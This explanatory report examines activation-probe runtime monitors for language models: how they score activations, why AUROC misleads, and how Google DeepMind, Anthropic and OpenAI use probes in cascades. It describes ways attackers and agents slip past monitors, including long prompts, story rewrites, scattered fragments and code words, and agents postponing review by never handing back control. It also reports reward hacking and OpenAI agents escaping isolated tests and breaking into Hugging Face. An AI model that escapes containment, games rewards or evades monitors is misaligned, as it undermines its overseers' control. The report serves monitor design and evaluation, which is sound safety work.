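# Interpretability-based runtime monitors: the checks needed before trusting them in deployment

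## What an activation monitor is and what its accuracy score measures

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a language model. It reads numbers that the model computes internally while processing text, and raises an alarm when they resemble those that accompany harmful requests or unwanted behaviour. The technique comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The more obvious alternative is to have a second language model read and judge the conversation. This works, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that it could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. An activation monitor adds very little cost because it reuses numbers the monitored model already computes.

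Developers now run such monitors in production and commonly summarise each monitor's quality in a single accuracy figure. That figure has a precise meaning, which is narrower than people tend to assume.

### From activation to alarm

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers usually record activations from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that each layer passes to the next. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. An activation can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

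An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) stress in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* that the model also computes activations the same way whether it is reading a prompt or writing a reply. So a monitor can score a reply while the model is still writing it.

The simplest reader of activations is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects labelled texts (harmful and harmless requests, say), runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a set of weights that tells the two groups apart. The model itself stays frozen throughout. The probe then gives any new activation h the score

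s = w·h + b

where w is the list of fitted weights, one per entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h means: multiply matching entries and add up the results. A logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if p exceeds a chosen threshold.

The weights w can also be drawn as an arrow, which gives a direction in activation space when rescaled to length one. The score measures only how far the activation lies along that direction. As Tsatsos notes, an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score.

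A message has many tokens, hence many activations, so a monitor includes a rule for combining token scores into one score for the message, as well as the probe's weights. The basic linear probe in Kramár and colleagues averages over tokens, which can fail on long inputs. Suppose a harmful passage takes up ten tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, and those tokens score 4 while all the others score −1. The average is −0.95, barely above the −1 it would be if every token were harmless. Taking the maximum gives 4 instead, but then a single harmless token with a high score can trigger a false alarm.

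### One probe, nine activations

This example uses invented numbers and a two-dimensional activation space. Training has produced w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3. Since w already has length one, the direction is w itself. There are nine new activations, four from harmful requests and five from harmless ones.

| Activation h | Request | Score s | Logistic output p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | harmful | 2.0 | 0.88 |
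| (4, 3) | harmful | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| (5, 1) | harmful | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| (3, 2) | harmless | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| (1, 2) | harmful | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| (2, 1) | harmless | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| (0, 2) | harmless | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1) | harmless | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| (1, 0) | harmless | −2.4 | 0.08 |

For the activation (5, 1), the sum is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 − 3 = 0.8. With the threshold at p = 0.5, the monitor raises four alarms. Three of them are right, out of four harmful requests, so the detection rate is 75%. One is wrong, out of five harmless requests, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Other thresholds give other pairs of rates:

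| Threshold on p | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0% |

(A threshold of 0.65 would catch three of the four with no false alarms at all. But that is a threshold picked after looking at these nine answers, which is why developers fix it on separate data.)

The figure that most papers report is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold sweeps across its whole range. The area under it equals a simple probability, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

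AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen positive (harmful) example, S⁻ is the score of a randomly chosen negative one, and ties count half. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly gets 1.

The table above gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless activation. The harmful activation scores higher in 19 of them. In the other pair, the harmful activation (1, 2) scores −0.8 and the harmless activation (3, 2) scores 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 19/20, or 0.95. It is the same in every row of the threshold table because the calculation doesn't use a threshold.

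AUROC can also stay the same when the monitor starts catching fewer harmful requests. If a change in the style of the incoming text lowered all nine scores by 1, the ranking would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.95. But at the old threshold of 0.5, the monitor would catch two harmful requests instead of three.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect no harmful messages at a low false-alarm rate. In a larger invented example, 20 of 1,000 harmless messages score above every harmful message and the other 980 score below every harmful message, so the AUROC is 0.98. Keeping the false-alarm rate to at most 1% requires a threshold above at least ten of the 20 high-scoring harmless messages. That threshold is also above every harmful message, so the monitor detects none of them.

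A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch when its false-alarm rate is kept low. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Their mean AUROC across test datasets was above 0.91, yet the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%, so the weakness is not unique to probes. Gao reports on a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out instructions that an attacker has planted in its input. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

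AUROC and the detection rate at a chosen threshold can even move in opposite directions. In an exploratory run on a different task, predicting refusals, Gao retrained a probe to optimize only its performance at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms than before. Gao had already seen the test results, so the run shows that this can happen but not how often.

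These rates also don't show what fraction of alarms would be genuine in deployment. McKenzie and colleagues tested on equal numbers of high- and low-stakes cases, and real traffic is far from balanced. Suppose one message in 1,000 is high-stakes. Out of 100,000 messages, a monitor with their rates would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise about 999 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 24 would be genuine. That may be fine if an alarm only triggers a closer look by a more expensive model, but it would be hard to defend if each alarm blocked a user.

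### From thermometer to safeguard

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as tools for studying image-recognition networks, not as alarms. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same object. Like a thermometer, a probe takes a reading without changing what it measures. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of a probe trained to name the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block they measured.

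Probe accuracy improves with depth because later layers put information about the picture into a form that a weighted sum can extract more easily. Later layers cannot contain more of that information than earlier ones, since they compute everything from the earlier layers' output. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how much a linear classifier can extract from a layer, and Alain and Bengio used it that way to understand and debug networks.

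In principle, turning a probe into a safeguard is simple: keep it running on the deployed model and connect its output to an alarm. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, argued that simple probes could compete with strong text classifiers in overseeing deployed language models, and that the two made different enough mistakes to be worth combining. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that probes use about one-millionth of the computation of language-model monitors of similar quality. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse.

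A monitor can use features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents each activation as a combination of features from a very large dictionary. Only a few features are active on any one token, and many of them respond to a single recognisable concept. Mallagundla and Patel trained monitors on such features to label each token of a reply with one of seven business topics, and found that monitors on raw activations had to be several times larger to match them. Researchers disagree about whether these features make monitors better in general. Mallagundla and Patel cite comparisons that found no consistent gain over simpler baselines, but also a system at Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, that detected personal data better than other probing methods did.

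A probe only reads the model's activations, but two other operations change them. Ablation removes a direction from the activations while the model runs. For a direction w of length one, *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the edited activation as h′ = h − (h·w)w. Steering adds a direction d, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations to change what the model does. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used steering to make a model refuse questions about things that do not exist.

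### Four claims behind one number

When a developer reports that a monitor has an AUROC of 0.95, readers may take it to support any of these:

- the probe separates the test examples;
- the model uses what the probe reads;
- the alarm keeps its error rates in use;
- acting on the alarm improves the outcome.

An AUROC is direct evidence for only one item on the list, that the probe separates the test examples. Even that result depends on the choice of examples. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" is one of the harmless ones). Across four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest prompts of types absent from training, but from 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, a set that other researchers had built in a different way.

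A probe could score perfectly on information that no later layer uses, because fitting it takes only activations and labels and doesn't involve how the model uses those activations. Testing whether the model uses the information requires removing it and observing the model's behaviour. Jiang shows that the usual way of removing it, ablating the probe's own direction, leaves the information readable elsewhere in the layer.

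A monitor's error rates apply to a particular threshold and stream of data, and may not hold if either changes. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest and applied it unchanged to the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. It caught between 19% and 34% of them, depending on the model, because those prompts received lower scores overall. This resembles the uniform shift in the toy example, except that the monitor also became somewhat worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

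High detection accuracy does not show that steering along the same direction will correct the problem. Galeone and colleagues found that a small Gemma model's activations separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along one of the perfectly separating directions made the model refuse less and fabricate more. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for steering hallucinations away with probe directions, across several architectures. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best direction for probing a concept differed from the best direction for steering it in all six main comparisons, and in 59 of 60 comparisons in a sweep across layers.

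An operator can also respond to an alarm by blocking the reply, looking up the facts or calling in a person. Each response has drawbacks and failure modes that can't be determined from the probe's properties. Gao cites earlier work in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower a system's success rate once its warnings triggered interventions. Partly for this reason, Gao treats the benefit of intervening as a question for a separate audit, however good the alarm is.

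## How probes are used in deployed systems

Which error rates are acceptable for a monitor depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm blocks the reply with no further check, then with each false alarm a user who did nothing wrong is denied a reply. The operator therefore needs a false-alarm rate well below 1%, and has to accept the misses caused by the high threshold this requires.

If an alarm only passes the conversation to a model that takes more compute to run, a false alarm uses some extra computation and the user never notices. The threshold can then be much lower. It also has to be lower, because the second model checks only the conversations the probe flags and can't catch anything the probe misses.

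When people review alarms, their time limits how many alarms can be handled. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each alarm can handle 24 in an eight-hour shift, or 0.0024% of the conversations on a service with a million a day. Human review therefore tends to come last, after stages that use fewer resources have removed most of the false alarms. Anthropic and OpenAI both put probes first in such a sequence, called a cascade, in which each monitor uses more resources than the one before.

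### Why a probe suits the first stage

McKenzie and colleagues tested how well probes could fill this role for high-stakes conversations, such as those where a chatbot gives medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the training data. In their first attempts, a few words were enough to identify the high-stakes messages, so a probe could have learned those words instead of the stakes. They then asked GPT-4o to invent situations and write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also dropped ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort.

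The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, attempts to provoke harmful replies and examples of tool use. GPT-4o labelled these as well. Manual checks mostly agreed with its labels, but the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes.

The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining token scores into one score for the conversation. Three were averages over all tokens: a plain mean, a mean weighted by the scores themselves, and an "attention" mean, in which the probe learns a second set of weights for how much each token counts. The others took the highest token score, the last token's score, or the highest average over any 40-token window. The three averages did best overall, and the last-token probe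 did consistently badly. The researchers explain this by saying that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

On AUROC, the best probes beat language-model monitors with 1 billion parameters and prompted monitors with 8 and 12 billion. They did worse than prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, and worse than an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) for the task. At a 1% false-alarm rate, even the prompted 8-billion-parameter model did better than the probes. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. Probes are better suited to use as a filter, because they caught far more of the high-stakes cases at false-alarm rates of 20–40%.

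Counting arithmetic operations shows how much less computation a probe needs than a separate classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A linear probe on every layer takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A probe on a single layer takes only 8,192, about a millionth of the classifier's total, which matches the reduction McKenzie and colleagues report.

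The million-fold saving in compute applies only to the probe, though. A probe with a 20% false-alarm rate still sends a fifth of harmless traffic to the more compute-intensive model, so the cascade uses about a fifth of the compute needed to run that model on everything.

McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade that scores every conversation with a probe, sends those closest to the median score to a language model, and averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model checking 40% of conversations, the cascade did as well as that model alone checking all of them. Adding a probe also helped language models that were weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. It didn't raise the peak performance of the strongest monitor, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but the cascade came close to that performance with much less computation.

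The rule of checking cases near the median score probably won't work on live traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell where the two groups met. In traffic where one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, the median conversation is ordinary, so an operator would have to look for uncertain cases at much higher scores.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Handwritten tests also exposed some simple failures. A question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors counted as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". A request for help harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

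### Long inputs

The Barcelona prompt surrounds a harmful request with harmless text. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so the harmless text around a harmful request can be thousands of times longer.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Even short prompts are hard to classify because a request to attack a system can closely resemble a request to defend one, and both look like ordinary programming. To test long inputs, the researchers placed attack requests before, after or among whole code repositories. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

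Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts because the activations for the full set of long prompts did not fit in the training chips' memory. Working around that limit made training 22 times as expensive.

The standard designs then failed on long prompts. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Attention weights help by giving suspicious tokens more influence, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh them. If each of the ten harmful tokens in the earlier 1,000-token example got 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the average would rise from −0.95 to 1.5. With the same ten tokens and weights in a 900,000-token prompt, the average would be −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

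The researchers' MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum. It has several sets of weights, v₁ to v_H, and computes

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it. Each set of weights picks out its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up those scores. The drawback of a maximum, false alarms from stray tokens, gets worse with length. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, then a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

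As a compromise, their selected design slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. Distant text can't dilute the score, and neighbouring tokens usually offset a single stray high score. The table gives error rates for these designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as the monitor.

| Test | Linear, mean | Attention | MultiMax | Ten-token windows | Prompted Flash |
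|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: multi-turn security talk | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
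| Missed: multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

The windowed probe largely fixes the long-input problem without any long training examples. It helps much less with attacks that build up over several turns or that Gemini 2.5 Pro has rewritten as stories. Prompted Flash misses about half as many attacks of both kinds, but it is worse than the windowed probe on long attacks and known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

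All these rates also depend on how the researchers chose the thresholds. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. An average weighted this way can hide a high miss rate. The linear averaging probe has a weighted error of only 6.2% despite missing nearly every long attack. A linear probe that takes the peak of a moving average missed just 1.7% of long attacks, but its weighted error is higher, at 8.6%, because it raised so many false alarms.

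By the same measure, the windowed probe scored 2.6% and prompted Flash 2.0%. The paper claims at one point that a close variant of the windowed probe outperforms all the language models, but its results table puts that variant at 2.5%, behind both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results better support the introduction's claim, which is roughly that the probes are comparable to the language models at a fraction of the cost.

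Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. It found designs similar to MultiMax, and its best design performed about as well as the windowed probe.

In earlier work, McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging probe scores over the whole conversation worked better than using maxima or windows, the reverse of the Gemini result on long prompts. The targets differ, since the stakes of a conversation can be spread across all of it, while an attack request may take up a single line. One pooling rule seems unlikely to be best for both, so a team has to test the rule on its own target and at the lengths it expects.

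Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with a prompted model in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe alone passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one as attacks, while the prompted model decides the ones in between. Referring 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the cost saving.

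### What a cascade costs and whom it refuses

The Gemini probes read one middle layer and score only prompts. Anthropic's system reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores the prompt together with the reply so far as the model writes. It is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues chose to score whole exchanges because of two kinds of attack on Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which examined prompts and replies separately. Some attackers scattered fragments of a harmful request through code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the reply looked innocent without the prompt.

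Scoring a reply while it is still unfinished makes training harder. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each position t. They then weight each position's training error by

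wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions k and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A position that scores 3 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores −1. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at little cost, even if harm comes later. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised, which is appropriate when a single alarm can cut off the reply.

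The researchers tested a probe of this kind, trained on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. It missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks, almost matching a classifier fine-tuned from the much more expensive Claude Haiku 4.5. This is some of the best evidence that a probe could block attacks on its own. But the attackers had not been trying to evade this probe, and it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The probe and the Haiku classifier together worked substantially better than either alone.

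In the production design, the probe scores every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the probe also affects the second decision.

The average cost per exchange of any two-stage cascade is

C = c₁ + e·c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. Anthropic had already built a cascade without a probe. Its first stage was a small language model costing about a third as much as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ as the unit, that comes to 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. A probe makes c₁ almost zero. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the cost falls to about 0.055, an eightfold saving, which agrees with the figure the researchers report.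 Most of this saving comes from removing the language model that had to read everything.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small language model, then Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
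| Probe, then Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The refusal rate for the probe-first system comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system ran alongside the live service on a month of production traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, to show what it would have refused. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the full system would have refused 50. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. The 50 include any correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%.

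Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025. The probe doesn't explain this large drop, because the cascade without a probe had an even lower rate, 0.036%. The probe mainly reduced the compute needed.

The evidence that the probe also made the system harder to break is weak. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the probe-first system produced only one high-risk jailbreak, defined as one that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But if the true rate were the same as for the cascade without a probe, that many hours would produce one or none about half the time. It is reasonable to conclude that the eightfold saving did not obviously weaken the defence.

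### The traffic that probes let through

In the Gemini and Anthropic cascades, no later stage checks traffic that the probe does not flag. OpenAI's system partially checks such traffic. It also monitors OpenAI's own agents for misconduct, rather than looking for harmful requests from users.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating. The company claims that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that its probes can detect it efficiently in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and these claims are about its own technology.

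OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four layers of detection followed by a human response. Activation probes are the first layer, called "layer 0". SecurityWeek reported in August that OpenAI planned for such classifiers to inspect the model's activity at every token it generates. According to NDTV Profit, a language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

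OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It also sends the language-model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the post, explains that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

As a backup to the probes, a 5% sample adds little. If the probes catch a share d of bad cases, the reviewer sees d + 0.05(1 − d) of them, so a detection rate of 80% becomes 81%. The sample could help more when an agent misbehaves over a long period. For a run with 50 bad steps, the chance of reviewing at least one would be 92% if OpenAI sampled each step independently, but 5% if it sampled whole runs. The two press accounts give the percentage but not the unit sampled.

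The sample is more useful for measurement, because without it an operator has no direct way to find out what the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three bad cases in a 5% sample of the traffic the probes didn't escalate, the best estimate is that the probes missed about 60. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few cases (the plausible range is about 12 to 175), and it will be too low if the reviewer also misses some. In a system that escalates 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's does, reviewing this sample would nearly double the load on the second stage.

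Some of OpenAI's most important traffic skips the probes. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs (in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by trial and reward) and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, go straight to the language-model reviewer, which checks all of this traffic. It attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean that they raise too many alarms on such traffic to be useful as a filter.

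The system's best-known success came from a replay of recorded behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misconduct monitors were not running on those tests. OpenAI later ran the recorded behaviour through its strengthened system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

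The replayed activity may have gone through the probes despite the reported exemption, which covers training runs and Codex traffic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places the incident in internal cybersecurity evaluations. But neither NDTV Profit nor Diario TI identifies the layer that caught the activity, and the random sample could have picked it up even if the probes had missed it. The replay is evidence for the whole system on one known incident, and OpenAI had strengthened that system in response to the same incident, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for the probes. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post contains no detection rates and that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

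A real incident from September probably has even less bearing on the probes. Within 15 minutes, OpenAI's monitors flagged a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training run, and a person began looking at the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning. If this was a frontier run and the exemption already applied, the probes were not run on its traffic.

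Gaps in coverage can matter as much as the quality of the classifier. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could put off review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found. A probe that scores every token could raise an alarm before the agent stops, but that only helps if a person or another part of the system acts on the alarm while the agent is still running.

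False alarms limit how often OpenAI can ask people to review alerts, even after several stages of filtering. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic reach staff during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Overnight, this would turn a request for human review into an automatic block, so the false-alarm rate would have to be low enough to justify blocking activity without review.

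## Stating the monitor's claim and testing what the probe reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. A team that says its probe detects prompt injection could mean that it detects the planted instructions, or that it predicts whether the agent will follow them. If the agent ignores a planted instruction, the first kind of probe should raise an alarm and the second should not. If the team doesn't choose one meaning before testing, it can later pick whichever suits the results.

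Gao proposes first writing the claim down in eight fields, which he calls an Operational Validity Contract. The table below shows these fields for his planted-instruction experiment. The experiment uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents encounter planted instructions while working on a user's task. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Field | What the team has to settle | Entry for this probe |
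|---|---|---|
| Target | What the probe predicts | Whether the rest of the run carries out the attacker's goal |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could read at that moment | The full visible history, including the tool result with the planted text |
| Identity | Which related examples must stay on the same side of a data split | All cases built on the same user task, with the model held fixed |
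| Timing | When the probe takes its reading | At the first request to the model after that tool result, before the agent acts on it |
| Unit | What an alarm applies to | One attack case, represented by ten attempts |
| Comparator | What the probe has to beat | A classifier using the visible text, details of the tools, and three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Calibration | Which data fix the threshold | Separate cases, using the highest score among each case's safe attempts |
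| Cost | What the monitor and its alarms cost | Alarms on safe attempts, set against unsafe attempts caught; the cost of intervening is unmeasured |

Every case in this experiment contains planted instructions, so a probe that only recognised them could not tell the cases apart. The unit is ten attempts per case, which suits a system that retries its tasks. An operator who runs each task once would need a new calibration and a new test. Gao treats a change to any field as a new claim, so the old result carries over only if the team can justify assuming that the change makes no difference.

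Gao found that reading the activations added no measurable delay to single requests and 0.067% to batches of eight, but did not measure how much human review the monitor required or how much work it blocked, so an operator can't conclude from this experiment that the monitor is worth running.

### What each level of claim requires

Representation accessibility, the weakest of Gao's three levels, means that a probe can extract the target from the activations. To provide evidence for it, a team freezes the probe's settings and then obtains a good ranking score, such as AUROC, on held-out cases.

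Restricted predictive value means that the activations predict better than a stated text baseline with access to the same moment in the run. It is "restricted" because the gain holds only against that baseline. The team has to fix a minimum gain in advance, and the confidence interval for the gain has to lie above zero. The interval must be calculated over independent cases, and ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent cases.

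To show that the alarm policy is valid, the team also needs to set the threshold on separate data and keep the false-alarm rate within budget on the test set. The detection rate must be adequate, and the test set needs enough positive cases to measure it. The team also needs to check whether performance carries over to deployment and state the costs.

The AgentDojo probe got no further than representation accessibility. In cross-validation on the training cases, the text baseline had an AUROC of 0.902 and the probe 0.892. Combining them gave 0.888, so the activations added nothing. (No monitor in Gao's four test settings reached alarm-policy validity.)

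### The information ceiling

There is a mathematical reason to expect a strong text baseline to be hard to beat. Let O be everything the model has read, A the resulting activation and Y the outcome that the probe predicts. The model computes A from O by a fixed procedure f, so A = f(O), and Gao writes the consequence as

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reduces uncertainty about Y once O is known. O determines A, so the reduction is zero. Equivalently, any alarm rule h on the activation is also a rule on the text, h(f(O)), which runs the model on the text and applies the probe. The best possible text rule therefore does at least as well as the best possible activation rule.

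But the best possible text rule might be as complicated as the language model itself, and practical text monitors are much simpler. Suppose an agent reviews invoices, and each log contains either "approve" or "reject" and either "valid" or "forged", with all four combinations equally common. Approving a forged invoice or rejecting a valid one is a mistake. A classifier that adds up one weight per word can't get an AUROC above 0.5 here, because each word appears in one mistake and one correct decision, so any weight that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other.

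Now suppose the model works out whether the decision fits the invoice, and one number in its activation is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. A linear probe then gets an AUROC of 1. All the information was in the log, but the model had already combined the words. A text classifier with a weight for each pair of words would also get an AUROC of 1.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information relative to a limited class of predictors. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts an intercepted message.

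A probe can beat a practical text monitor, and that may be a good reason to deploy it. But better performance is not evidence that the activations contain information that the text lacks. To claim that the probe needs less data or compute, a team would have to compare the two at matched data or compute.

The ceiling argument does not apply if the text baseline gets less input than the model did. Suppose the baseline reads only the user's message, while the model also reads a tool result containing planted instructions. The activations can then carry information the baseline cannot get, so the probe may easily outperform it. But a simple word counter might do just as well as the probe if it could read the tool result. Gao therefore requires the claim to name any input the baseline lacks. Otherwise, readers may credit the model's internal state with an advantage that came from withheld text.

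### Building a fair text baseline

Most text baselines in this literature use TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to words that appear in most texts. Tsatsos tried four inputs: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. For the first three, he fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as his probe, on the same eight data splits. He used the best of the four, the character classifier, as the text baseline.

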